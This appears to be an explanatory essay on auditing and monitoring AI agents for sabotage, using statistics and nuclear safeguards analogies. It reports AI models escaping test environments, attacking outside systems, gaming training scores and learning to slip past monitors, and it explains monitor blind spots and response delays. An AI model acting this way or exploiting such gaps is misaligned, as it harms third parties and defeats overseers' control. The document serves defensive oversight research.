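Researchers in intrusion detection, the automatic monitoring of computer systems for break-ins, call this the base-rate problem. People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued, contrary to the usual view at the time, that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion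 Detection*, warns that a low enough false-alarm rate may be unattainable in some cases.

An operator needs a policy between acting on every flag and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as one such option, because responding to every signal is expensive when intruders are rare and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

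The false-alarm rate also depends on the work. Anthropic has classifiers that block dangerous hacking, and they would have stopped all three of the break-ins it examined almost immediately, because the instructions told the models to attack a (supposedly fictional) company. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in its cybersecurity tests because they flag too much. A flag would be informative in ordinary coding tasks, but a hacking exercise triggers one from the start, whether or not the model goes on to misbehave.

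Some real monitors raise far fewer alarms than the one in the example, which raised one flag per 900 episodes. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories, or records of agents' work, in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and none reached the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 20,000 trajectories, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system.

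A team can easily read 200 alerts a month. But a monitor that misses many attempts would also raise few alerts, so the low number is not evidence of a low miss rate. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss an attempt that looks like ordinary work.

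### Random, ranked and mixed selection

Once reviewers have dealt with the flagged episodes, the operator has to choose which unflagged ones to audit. Many monitors give each episode a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold, so an obvious choice is the episodes just below it. Whether this finds missed attempts depends on why the monitor missed them.

The table gives the chance that 50,000 audits with a sensitivity of 80% find at least one sabotage attempt in each of two situations. In the first, the monitor narrowly missed two attempts, and both are among the 25,000 unflagged episodes with the highest scores. In the second, the monitor missed 100 attempts because of a blind spot, and all of them have very low scores.

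| How the operator chooses | Two narrow misses | 100 attempts in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8% | 98% |
| Highest scores first | 96% | 0% |
| Half by score, half at random | 96% | 87% |

The mixed audit is nearly as good as the better of the other two in both situations. If the operator chose only a tenth of the audits at random, the chance of exposing the blind spot would fall to about a third.

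The example favors ranking because it puts both narrow misses near the top of the list. A real score may rank misses lower. Random audits don't depend on any assumption about the score, and they are the only audits where the operator can scale up the number of misses found to estimate the total.

An operator could easily abandon random audits, because audits ranked by score will probably find more sabotage attempts per hour in most years. Ranked audits concentrate on the kinds of attempts that the score picks up. If a manager moved reviewers to wherever they had found the most attempts, no random audits would be left, and reviewers would find the score's blind spots only by accident.

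Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in hospitals, where employees sometimes open patients' records without a good reason. *Audit Games* (2013) models an auditor who sets the probability of auditing each access to a record and the severity of the punishment. The employee then chooses a target, knowing this policy. This assumption is pessimistic, but it follows the computer security principle that a safeguard should still work when everyone knows how it operates.

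A small example, without punishments, shows why such an auditor spreads the effort. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks on payment systems, where an undetected attempt costs $10,000, and 1,000 on documentation, where it costs $2,000. The operator can afford 1,000 audits, and each audit catches any attempt in the task it covers. If the operator audits only payment tasks, the expected loss from each documentation attempt is $2,000. If the audits are split equally, the expected loss from each payment attempt is $5,000. Auditing 833 payment tasks and 167 documentation tasks, chosen at random within each group, reduces the expected loss to about $1,667 per attempt in either group. This split also minimises the highest expected loss per attempt for an operator who has no idea where the attempts will be.

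Organisations can't always assign any reviewer to any case. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each review only some of the cases, such as managers who check only their own staff. An AI company would have the same problem if only a few people were allowed to read transcripts from a confidential project.

Alerts add a further complication because nobody knows in advance how many there will be. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) argues that audit games therefore fit alerts poorly, since they assume the attacker knows the exact set of targets before acting. It also criticises an earlier model in which the defender ranked alert types before seeing the day's alerts and finished each type before starting the next. On a day with many false alarms of the top type, reviewers might never reach the others, and an attacker who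 knew the ranking could exploit this.

*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) proposes reviewing alert types in a random order and capping the budget for each, so that any type might be reviewed early and none can use up all the reviewers' time. For AI agents, the types could be kinds of suspicious behaviour, such as unusual network access or changes to tests.

Auditors also need to make the budget last, because alerts arrive one at a time and an auditor who reads every early one may run out before the year ends. In *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), the auditor sets the audit probability for each new alert from the remaining budget and the number of alerts still expected. If 300 audits remain and the operator expects 6,000 more alerts, the average probability should be about 5%, and it should fall if alerts arrive faster than expected.

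These models assume that the auditor knows what the attacker wants. *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games* (2022) argues that such complete information is hard to get in a real audit, and proposes a strategy that works without it. The objection is stronger for AI agents, whose goals are harder to guess than those of a nosy hospital employee. Agents also take many forbidden actions because they misread instructions or are overzealous, not in response to any audit policy. The models are good support for keeping part of an audit random, but an AI company can't use them to determine what the proportion should be.

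### Anthropic's transcript searches

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and within a day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. This account comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

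The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company found them in August while collecting material for METR.

This was a failure of coverage, because the incident was in a different set from the 141,006 runs. Reading more of those runs, or reading them more carefully, could not have found it. The formulas above apply only if all the attempts are among the N episodes.

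Anthropic then searched more widely, through roughly 481 million transcripts that included training runs, logs from subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and narrowed the transcripts to 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at a minute each. According to Anthropic, the review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse.

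This audit was ranked selection on a huge scale. The filter is sensible, since a model can hardly break into a company over the internet without leaving an address in the record, but checking it is harder. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 472 million discarded transcripts at random and found no sign of internet access, up to 472,000 of the rest (one in a thousand) could still contain one. This check would expose a badly broken filter but could not rule out a few missed incidents.

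The search found all four known incidents, which is the best available evidence of its sensitivity. If it recognises each incident with probability w, it finds all four with probability w⁴, which is 5% when w is 47%. Finding all four therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that its sensitivity is at least about 47%. At that sensitivity, if there were two further incidents, the search would miss both 28% of the time.

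Even that is generous, because it treats the four incidents as independent tests. All of them took place in environments built by the same outside company, and Anthropic knew about them before it designed the wider search. Anyone writing instructions for such a search would naturally describe the cases they had already seen. An unfamiliar kind of incident could be much harder to find, particularly because the reviewer was a Claude model and a Claude-based monitor had already missed the Mythos 5 attack.

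The result is still useful, because the search covered the material that the first one had missed and would almost certainly have found at least one new break-in if there had been many equally serious ones. At a sensitivity of 47%, only about one search in 600 would miss all of ten further incidents, assuming each had an independent chance of discovery.

Other organisations have published less information. METR (2026) announced at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. When a scan finds nothing and there are no known incidents to check it against, its sensitivity is untested. Anyone running such a scan could test it by hiding prepared transcripts of incidents among the real ones. If the scan found all of 60 varied and independent examples, that would support a sensitivity of at least 95% for similar incidents.

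## Adding up weak evidence across episodes

An agent could make many sabotage attempts that each look almost like ordinary work. A monitor that judges one episode at a time would have little reason to flag any of them, and a reviewer might be unsure about each one too. The attempts may still be detectable as a group, because random variation in suspicion scores largely averages out over many episodes, so a small but consistent increase caused by the attempts becomes visible.

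*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) uses a monitor that scores every episode, rating the agent's behaviour from 0 to 10. Suppose the scores such a monitor gives to harmless episodes follow a bell curve, and a sabotage attempt raises the score by 0.3 standard deviations. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor has to flag scores more than 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, and it then flags only 2.1% of attempts.

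Now suppose the operator averages the scores of 100 episodes. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√100, or 0.1, so the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate drops to 0.233. If all 100 episodes contain attempts, their average score will be around 0.3, and the operator flags the group about 75% of the time.

Averaging scores across episodes can't replace checking each episode. A blatant attempt with a score of 5 would stand out on its own, but it adds only 0.05 to the average of 100 episodes, and that average would then exceed the threshold about 3% of the time.

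### When few of the episodes contain attempts

The 75% assumes that the agent makes an attempt in every episode of the group. Harmless episodes dilute the evidence quickly.

| Episodes with an attempt, out of 100 | Chance that the operator flags the average |
|---|---|
| 100 | 75% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 10 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 1.1% |

Averaging the scores of 100 episodes, ten of which contain sabotage attempts, works no better than scoring a single attempt. If a fraction f of n episodes contain attempts, and each attempt raises its episode's score by δ standard deviations, the average rises by fδ√n of its own standard deviations. If f falls to a tenth of its value, n must therefore grow a hundredfold to give the same chance of detection.

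This rules out pooling evidence from everything an operator's agents do. In the running example, one episode in ten thousand contains an attempt, so a 75% chance of detection would require ten billion episodes. At a million episodes a year, that would take ten thousand years.

Pooling can work only if the attempts are concentrated somewhere and the operator groups the episodes accordingly. If all 100 of the year's attempts fall within one project of 200 episodes, that project's average has a 42% chance of exceeding the threshold. In a project of 1,000 episodes, the chance is 8%. The operator doesn't know in advance which project to examine, and testing 5,000 projects of 200 episodes each at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms.

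*Magnet* (2026) takes a different approach to dilution. It addresses people who misuse AI agents by spreading a harmful goal over sessions that each look harmless. Its detector gathers the relevant pieces from different sessions into a small bundle of evidence, then judges that bundle instead of averaging over all the sessions. This in effect raises f, though the selection step can miss some kinds of evidence.

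### Wald's test

An operator who averages over 100 episodes has to wait for all 100, even if the first 40 already gave strong evidence of sabotage. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) developed a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, here that every episode contains an attempt and that none does. The operator starts a running total at zero. After each episode, the operator works out how probable the score is under each hypothesis, divides the first probability by the second, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to the total. For a score x and bell curves that are δ apart, the amount to add is

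δx − δ²/2

With δ = 0.3 this is 0.3x − 0.045. A score of 1 adds 0.255, and a perfectly average score of 0 subtracts 0.045.

Let α and β now be the false-alarm and miss rates of the whole test, not of the monitor on a single episode. The operator raises an alarm when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and clears the agent when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).

If the operator raises an alarm whenever the ratio reaches an upper threshold A, any series of scores that ends in an alarm is at least A times as probable when the agent is making attempts as when it isn't. Summing over all such series shows that the chance of a correct alarm, 1 − β, is at least A times the chance of a false one, α. So α is at most (1 − β)/A, and setting A to (1 − β)/α, using the intended error rates, keeps the actual false-alarm rate near its intended value. The lower threshold comes from the same argument applied to missed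 attempts.

An α of 1% and a β of 25% match the error rates of the test that averages 100 episodes, and give thresholds of 4.32 and −1.38. The total rises by 0.045 per episode on average if the agent always makes an attempt, and falls by 0.045 if it never does. The test therefore takes roughly 65 episodes to reach a decision if the agent always makes an attempt and 30 if it never does, instead of 100 in both cases. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, under either hypothesis.

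The proof covers only those two hypotheses. An agent that attempts sabotage in every tenth episode fits neither, and Wald's test would clear it about 98% of the time. The test would also clear an agent that behaved well at first and started attempting sabotage later. If the operator ignored the lower threshold and kept adding to the total, 200 harmless episodes would lower it to about −9, and the agent could then make about 200 attempts before the total returned to zero.

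### Page's test

The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954 for factories that wanted to notice when a production process had gone wrong. The cumulative sum test never lets the running total fall below zero, so good behaviour earns no credit. After episode n, the total is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

and the operator raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. The reference value k is usually halfway between the average scores with and without an attempt, which is 0.15 here. A score above 0.15 raises the total and a score below it lowers the total, but not past zero.

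Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, explain that Page's test is a series of Wald's tests. Each time the total returns to zero, it is as if one of Wald's tests had cleared the agent and another had begun. The series continues until one of them ends in an alarm.

Such a chain will almost certainly give a false alarm if it runs long enough, so its overall false-alarm rate isn't useful. Statisticians instead use its average run length, which is the average number of observations before an alarm. This equals the average length of one test in the chain divided by the chance that the test ends in an alarm. The run length should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is, and SAS, the statistical software company, describes choosing h and k to get the desired run lengths.

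The table compares Page's test, with h = 19.25, to a check that flags single scores above 3.72. Each gives a false alarm once in 10,000 episodes on average.

| Share of episodes with an attempt | Page's test: average episodes before an alarm | Single scores: average episodes before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | about 4,300 | about 8,200 |
| 50% | about 410 | about 4,800 |
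| All | about 114 | about 3,200 |

Page's test is 28 times as fast as the single-score check when every episode contains an attempt, but less than twice as fast when one in ten does.

Whether an operator should care about run lengths or error rates depends on whether it matters when a violation is detected. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) analyses an inspector who announces a test in advance. If the timing of detection doesn't matter, only the overall false-alarm and miss rates count, and the inspector may as well wait for all the evidence. If earlier detection is worth more, the average run lengths with and without a violation are enough to choose a test, at least as an approximation. This second case applies to an operator worried about an agent that spoils experiments week after week.

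### Sudden and gradual diversion of plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have tested these methods more thoroughly than anyone has for AI agents. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and extracts the plutonium, which moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid, so inspectors can't count it the way they count stored containers. Instead, they calculate a balance for each period by taking the plutonium present at the start, adding what came in, and subtracting what went out and what remains at the end. The result, called the material unaccounted for, would be zero if nobody took anything and every measurement were perfect.

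In a sudden (or abrupt) diversion, a thief removes a lot of material in a short time, and one balance may reveal it. In a gradual (or protracted) diversion, the thief takes a little in each period, and each loss is smaller than the measurement error. The obvious defence against gradual diversion is a running balance, the sum of the balances so far.

Avenhaus and colleagues compared six tests on a model plant that processes ten tonnes of plutonium a year and draws up a balance every five working days. The error in one balance has a standard deviation of 4 kg. If the plant recalibrated its instruments after every period, the errors would be independent and largely cancel, and the running balance after 60 periods (300 working days) would have a standard deviation of about 21 kg. Without recalibration, the standard deviation is 154 kg, nearly twenty times the 8 kg that inspectors worry about.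 About 15 tonnes pass through the plant in that time, so an instrument at the entrance that reads 1% too high throughout creates an apparent loss of 150 kg.

Successive balances are also linked, because the closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next. Sandia National Laboratories' *Historical context*, part of the documentation for a safeguards program, explains the usual correction. The program subtracts from each balance the value expected from all the earlier balances, then divides the remainder by its standard deviation. Page's test can treat these adjusted balances as independent.

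The table shows how often three of the tests detected a loss within the 60 periods. Each had an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Test | 50 kg lost in two bursts of six periods each | 500 kg lost evenly over all 60 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Running balance | 9% | 90% |
| Page's test on the original balances | 9% | 94% |
| Page's test on the adjusted balances | over 99% | 26% |

The adjustment removes whatever the balances have in common, including the error of a badly calibrated instrument, so a burst of theft becomes easy to see. But it also removes most of a steady loss that began on the first day, because such a loss looks just like calibration error. When 50 kg disappeared evenly over the first 40 periods, Page's test on the adjusted balances raised its alarm at about the 50th balance on average. The theft had already ended by then, and the test was detecting the change that occurred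 when the losses stopped.

A test that is best for eventual detection can also be poor for early detection. *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech) considers a thief who spreads a fixed total theft over time in the way that is hardest to detect. The inspector has the best chance of eventually detecting this thief by ignoring the intermediate balances and testing only the overall balance at the end, but a theft in the first week would then go unnoticed for 300 working days.

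Testing earlier reduces sensitivity because every test can give a false alarm. If an inspector runs 60 independent tests and wants an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, each test can have a rate of only 0.085%. Its threshold is then 3.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for a single test at the end. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* likewise concludes that detection cannot be both timely and as sensitive as possible.

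Avenhaus and colleagues found no test that was best against every pattern of loss. They suggest running two tests, one on the cumulative sum of the original balances and one on the adjusted balances. They warn against running all the proposed tests at once because that would produce too many false alarms.

*Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring* (Cipiti, Durán and colleagues, 2011) describes a later simulation that handled persistent errors more simply. The researchers ran their model plant without theft for a while, measured how far its balances drifted, and subtracted that drift from then on. When a simulated thief began removing 8 kg over 300 hours, Page's test raised an alarm after about 25 hours, when less than 1 kg was gone. It also detected a slower theft over 1,600 hours, after the researchers had retuned h and k for that part of the plant. The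 conditions made detection easier, because the instrument errors stayed constant throughout each run and the theft began only after the drift had been measured.

### What an AI operator would need

Monitors can be badly calibrated too. Suppose a monitor scores a whole group of episodes too high or too low, by an amount that varies from group to group with a standard deviation of 0.1. This error is too small to notice in a single episode, but it raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% when scores are averaged over 100 episodes, and to 41% over 10,000. Collecting more episodes makes the problem worse because averaging cancels the independent errors but not the shared one.

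The kind of work an agent does could easily cause a shared error. Security testing looks more suspicious than writing documentation, so an honest agent that does only security testing might score 0.3 too high in every episode. The pooled test would flag it as often as an agent that attempts sabotage in every episode. The operator therefore has to compare each group against harmless episodes of the same kind of work.

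If the operator uses the agent's first few weeks as the sample of harmless episodes, any sabotage attempts that begin on the first day will be counted as normal, like the plutonium that disappears steadily from the start. *Evaluation of Test- and Estimation Procedures for the Detection of Material Losses* proposes guarding a plant so closely during an initial period that nobody can take anything, and using that period to correct for constant errors. An AI operator could similarly have reviewers audit every episode in a baseline period. At 20 minutes each, a thousand episodes would take one person about two months, and any attempts the reviewers failed to recognise would still distort the baseline.

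The operator also needs to know which model version carried out each episode. A new version may write longer explanations or use different tools, which could shift its scores even if it behaves just as well. It may also be more or less likely to attempt sabotage, so combining episodes from an honest version and a dishonest one dilutes the evidence. The operator needs a new baseline for each version, and if the developer releases one every few weeks, a small project may not produce enough episodes before the next release.

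Operators need to keep transcripts for as long as the evidence takes to build up. If a project has ten episodes a week and all of them contain attempts, Page's test in the example takes 114 episodes, or about eleven weeks, to raise an alarm. An operator who deletes transcripts after 30 days would have only about 43 of those episodes left to examine. Keeping transcripts also lets operators recheck them later with a better monitor or a wider search. Anthropic found its fourth break-in about seven months after it happened, and only because the transcripts still existed.

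### False alarms and privacy

At one false alarm per 10,000 episodes, an operator with a million episodes a year would get about 100 false alarms. These take longer to investigate than an ordinary monitor's false alarms, because a pooled alarm points to a long run of episodes, none of which looks especially suspicious. Reading a run of 114 episodes at 20 minutes each takes a full working week, so 100 false alarms a year would keep about two people busy full time.

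Nuclear inspectors commonly use a much stricter standard, tuning their tests to a false-alarm probability of 5% per year, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 4*. Meeting that standard with a million episodes a year means raising the threshold h in Page's test from 19.25 to about 44. This makes false alarms about 2,000 times rarer, while the average detection delay grows only from 114 episodes to about 280.

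That trade-off is worthwhile against an agent that makes thousands of faint attempts, but the method doesn't help in the running example, where the agent makes only 100 a year. Even if those attempts came one after another in a single project, the total would rise to about 15 on average, far below the threshold of 44. If each attempt raised the score by a full standard deviation instead of 0.3, a test with the same false-alarm rate would need only about 30 attempts. So the method is suited to agents that try constantly or attempts that fall just short of a flag, but it can't catch attempts that are both rare and faint.

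Long records of a coding agent's work can contain employees' messages, customers' data and a company's unreleased plans, and anyone who steals the archive gets all of it. Linking episodes makes the records more intrusive, particularly if the operator groups the episodes by the person who assigned the tasks. Each employee then has a running suspicion score, which rises if their legitimate work happens to look unusual.

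Page's test lets an operator keep fewer transcripts. To run the test, the operator has to store only each group's current total. Reviewers need transcripts only after an alarm, and episodes from before the total last stood at zero contributed nothing to that alarm. An operator could therefore delete a group's transcripts each time its total returns to zero and keep the rest under restricted access. Deleted transcripts can't be rechecked later with a better monitor, so an operator might keep a small random sample for longer.

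## What happens after an attempt is caught

The operator's response to a catch determines how many more chances the agent gets. Suppose an agent would attempt sabotage ten times in each of 100 episodes if allowed to continue, and the monitor misses 2% of attempts. If the operator only blocks the actions the monitor catches, the agent makes 1,000 attempts, and at least one almost certainly succeeds. If the operator ends each episode at the first catch, the chance of at least one success falls to 87%. If the operator withdraws the agent at the first catch, before it can try again anywhere, the chance is 2%.

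### From blocking an action to retraining the model

The mildest response is to block only the action that was caught. The agent keeps working, and other copies are unaffected. This suits an agent that has misread an instruction, since it may finish the job another way. But thezvi, commenting on OpenAI's long-running model, warns that an advanced agent with unlimited tries will eventually find something the monitor doesn't flag if it can see what gets flagged. The monitor's miss rate would then rise with each try.

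The next option is to end the episode. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier the company built after its models broke into outside systems. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Copies of the agent working on other tasks continue, and anything the agent has already left behind remains. In AISI's July tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had created.

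A monitor can catch an attempt without stopping it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, explains that the monitor runs in parallel with the agent, so an action may finish before the monitor flags it. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo that action. For some types of request, OpenAI can send an alert but doesn't stop the conversation automatically, and the monitor doesn't cover one older type at all. Even an alert that records a successful pause doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped.

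The guide also tells developers not to retry blocked work automatically. Ordinary software often repeats a failed request, which is sensible when the cause is a bad connection. If a program restarted a blocked agent ten times, and the agent made an attempt each time, the agent would have an 18% chance of getting at least one attempt past a monitor that misses 2% of them.

An operator can also restrict the agent's access, perhaps by cutting off its internet connection or removing its permission to change payment systems. The agent can still make attempts, but fewer of them can do harm. If the share of unnoticed attempts that work falls from one in two to one in twenty, expected harm falls by 90%, the same as if the monitor missed a tenth as many attempts. Copies already running lose access immediately only if the system checks permissions at every action. A copy that received an access key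 when it started may be able to keep using it until someone cancels it.

Withdrawing the model means refusing new tasks and then ending the ones in progress. An operator who forgets to end those could leave thousands of copies working, some for days.

Retraining produces a new set of parameters, but copies already running keep the old ones until the operator replaces them, so retraining does not remove the need to withdraw those copies in the meantime. A developer who notices a problem during training can instead return to an earlier saved version. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its scores. The company resumed from a version saved before the model had learned to do this, and changed the training tasks so that it wouldn't learn it again.

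### The cost of delay

Suppose an agent makes c attempts a day, and D days pass between the first catch and its withdrawal. The monitor keeps blocking what it catches during that time. The agent makes cD further attempts, and the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^(cD)

If an agent makes ten attempts a day, the monitor misses 2% of them, and withdrawing the agent takes two days, the chance that the monitor misses at least one attempt during the delay is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Including the chance that it missed the first attempt raises the figure to 35%. A two-day delay is thus as risky as a stopping rule that allows twenty more catches, even if the operator decided to withdraw the agent at the first one.

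| Time from first catch to withdrawal | Further attempts, on average | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| 1 day | 10 | 18% |
| 2 days | 20 | 33% |
| 1 week | 70 | 76% |
| 30 days | 300 | 99.8% |

An operator who will accept a chance ε of a success in the interval can solve for the longest tolerable delay:

D = ln(1 − ε) / (c × ln(1 − β))

For a 1% chance, the operator in the example has about 70 minutes.

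Delay matters much less when attempts are rare. At 100 attempts a year, spread evenly, a two-day delay carries a risk of only about 1%. But attempts could easily come in clusters, because copies of one model often do similar work at the same time. The rate c also grows with the number of copies, so an operator who doubles the number of copies has to respond twice as fast to keep the same risk.

The formula starts at the first catch, but some of the worst delays in 2026 came before that point. AISI ended all its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its security alert on July 28, which would meet the 70-minute limit. But the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun on July 25, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation live. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers in its general network monitoring. Until then, no monitor could have blocked an attempt,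 so the miss rate for blocking was 100%.

By Anthropic's own account, an incident in April went undetected for roughly three months, US Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter to the company. Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and according to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

That criticism seems fair for the monitoring Anthropic had at the time, since Anthropic acknowledges that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It may be less true now, because Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviours from these incidents when tested on them. But Anthropic built those monitors after it knew about the incidents, so the test is weak evidence that they would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

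### Why an operator may wait for more evidence

A flag is often ambiguous. OpenAI tells developers that a flag means someone should review the agent's actions, not that the agent necessarily disobeyed its instructions. Withdrawing a model at every flag would mean repeatedly losing it to false alarms.

The more it costs to withdraw an agent, the more evidence an operator should want before doing so. Suppose withdrawing the agent for a week costs $1 million in lost work. Let p be the probability that the flag is genuine, and H the expected harm from leaving a dangerous agent in place. Withdrawal is worthwhile if pH is more than $1 million. In the example of a million episodes, about 9% of flags are genuine, so H would have to exceed about $11 million to justify acting on an unreviewed flag. If a reviewer confirms the attempt and p rises to 90%, the threshold for H falls to about $1.1 million.

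An operator can reasonably end the episode when the monitor flags an attempt, which loses only one task, and decide after a review whether to withdraw the agent. At ten attempts a day, each hour of review adds 0.8 percentage points to the risk. If the agent can do irreversible harm, the operator might suspend similar tasks until the review is over.

Roon, an OpenAI employee whom thezvi quotes, took it as a good sign for safety that the company had withdrawn "a well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress somewhat. Thezvi agrees with the withdrawal but thinks it should have been permanent. A company would lock out a person who kept trying to get around its security, and thezvi would treat a model the same way.

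Withdrawing a model differs from sacking an employee because the model's replacement often comes from the same developer and similar training, so it may have the same tendency to sabotage. This makes permanent withdrawal less useful than it sounds, but it does not justify leaving the model running while the developer looks for the cause.

Reviewers can also be too quick to dismiss an alert as a false alarm. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns, for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or scores that a model could game. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Although these flags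 were on training tasks, reviewers facing a queue of alerts about a popular agent could make the same mistake, and each correct alert they dismissed would give the agent another chance to attempt sabotage.

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model lets the user decide whether to continue. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, so a second reviewer may be worthwhile when the monitor flags something serious.

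### What retraining can and cannot remove

Developers can use caught attempts to train the model not to repeat them. But this training penalises only the attempts that the monitor catches, so the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer making attempts or by making only the kinds that the monitor misses. Both outcomes reduce the penalised behaviour, so training can produce either one without the model having any plan to deceive.

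In the example of a million episodes, the monitor catches 98 attempts a year and misses two. Suppose the developer retrains the model on the 98, and the model stops making attempts of those kinds but keeps making the other two. Catches fall from 98 to zero, but the harm stays the same. If the retraining also shifts one in twenty of the old attempts into a form the monitor misses, misses rise from two to about seven a year.

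The operator would also have been safer before the retraining, because a rule of withdrawing the agent the first time it was caught would have left it only a 2% chance of succeeding before then. After the retraining, the monitor never catches anything, so the rule never applies.

When Anthropic added a real-time monitor to its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, it adapted the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The company also tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because that could teach the model to hide its real reasoning. In 2026, it discovered that it had accidentally trained on written reasoning in some training runs.

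Thezvi similarly objects that OpenAI's repairs mostly catch the model's attempts without removing its motive to make them, and that repeated patching could teach a model to conceal its misalignment. If the behaviour is frequent, thezvi thinks it may be right to abandon the training run and start again, but concedes that this is currently an extremely demanding standard.

However, OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training the long-running model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. It also found that improving results on tests based on the observed failures led to safer behaviour in actual use. If a model oversteps because it has lost track of a restriction, better memory removes a cause of that behaviour.

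Anthropic re-created one of its incidents as a simulated task with no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world. On a test kept out of training, more alignment training also reduced biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

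Even if the fall from 80% to 30% carried over, its value would depend on which attempts remained. If monitors missed 2% of attempts both before and after the fall, it would prevent more than half of the successful ones. If the remaining attempts were harder to notice and monitors missed 5.3% of them, the benefit would disappear.

Another Anthropic experiment supports changing the training that causes the behaviour. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It had not behaved this badly before the extra training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Cheating during training can therefore lead to much more serious misbehaviour elsewhere, and repairing the environments might prevent this without teaching the model what a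 monitor flags. Anthropic does not think this is the only cause of its incidents, and it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

It is also unclear how long the improvements last. In one experiment, Claude devised training methods to correct alignment failures, but Anthropic did not test whether the gains survived extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic also warned that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

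A developer can keep one monitor and several kinds of test attempt out of the retraining to help tell whether the model attempts less sabotage or has only learned to avoid the training monitor. If the training monitor catches fewer attempts but the held-out monitor catches as many as before, the model has probably learned to avoid the training monitor. If both catch fewer, the improvement is more likely to be real, unless both monitors miss the same kinds of attempt. Random audits are the remaining check for that.

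### Pauses and returns in 2026

OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from internal use after finding behaviour that its tests had not anticipated. Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that judges a whole session instead of single actions. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI restored only limited access, and saw no serious circumvention of the new safeguards in the several weeks before its July 20 report. It made the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt less.

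A limited return helps partly by keeping the number of attempts per day low while the operator learns whether the repair worked. At a tenth of its usual activity, the agent in the delay example would make one attempt a day instead of ten. The chance of a success during a two-day delay would fall from 33% to 4%.

AISI also resumed its evaluation work gradually. After the July incident, it disabled internal access to the most capable models and paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. It committed to tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each test, and a review of how it designs tests. Roughly two months later, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reported that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI describes the work so far as a first phase.

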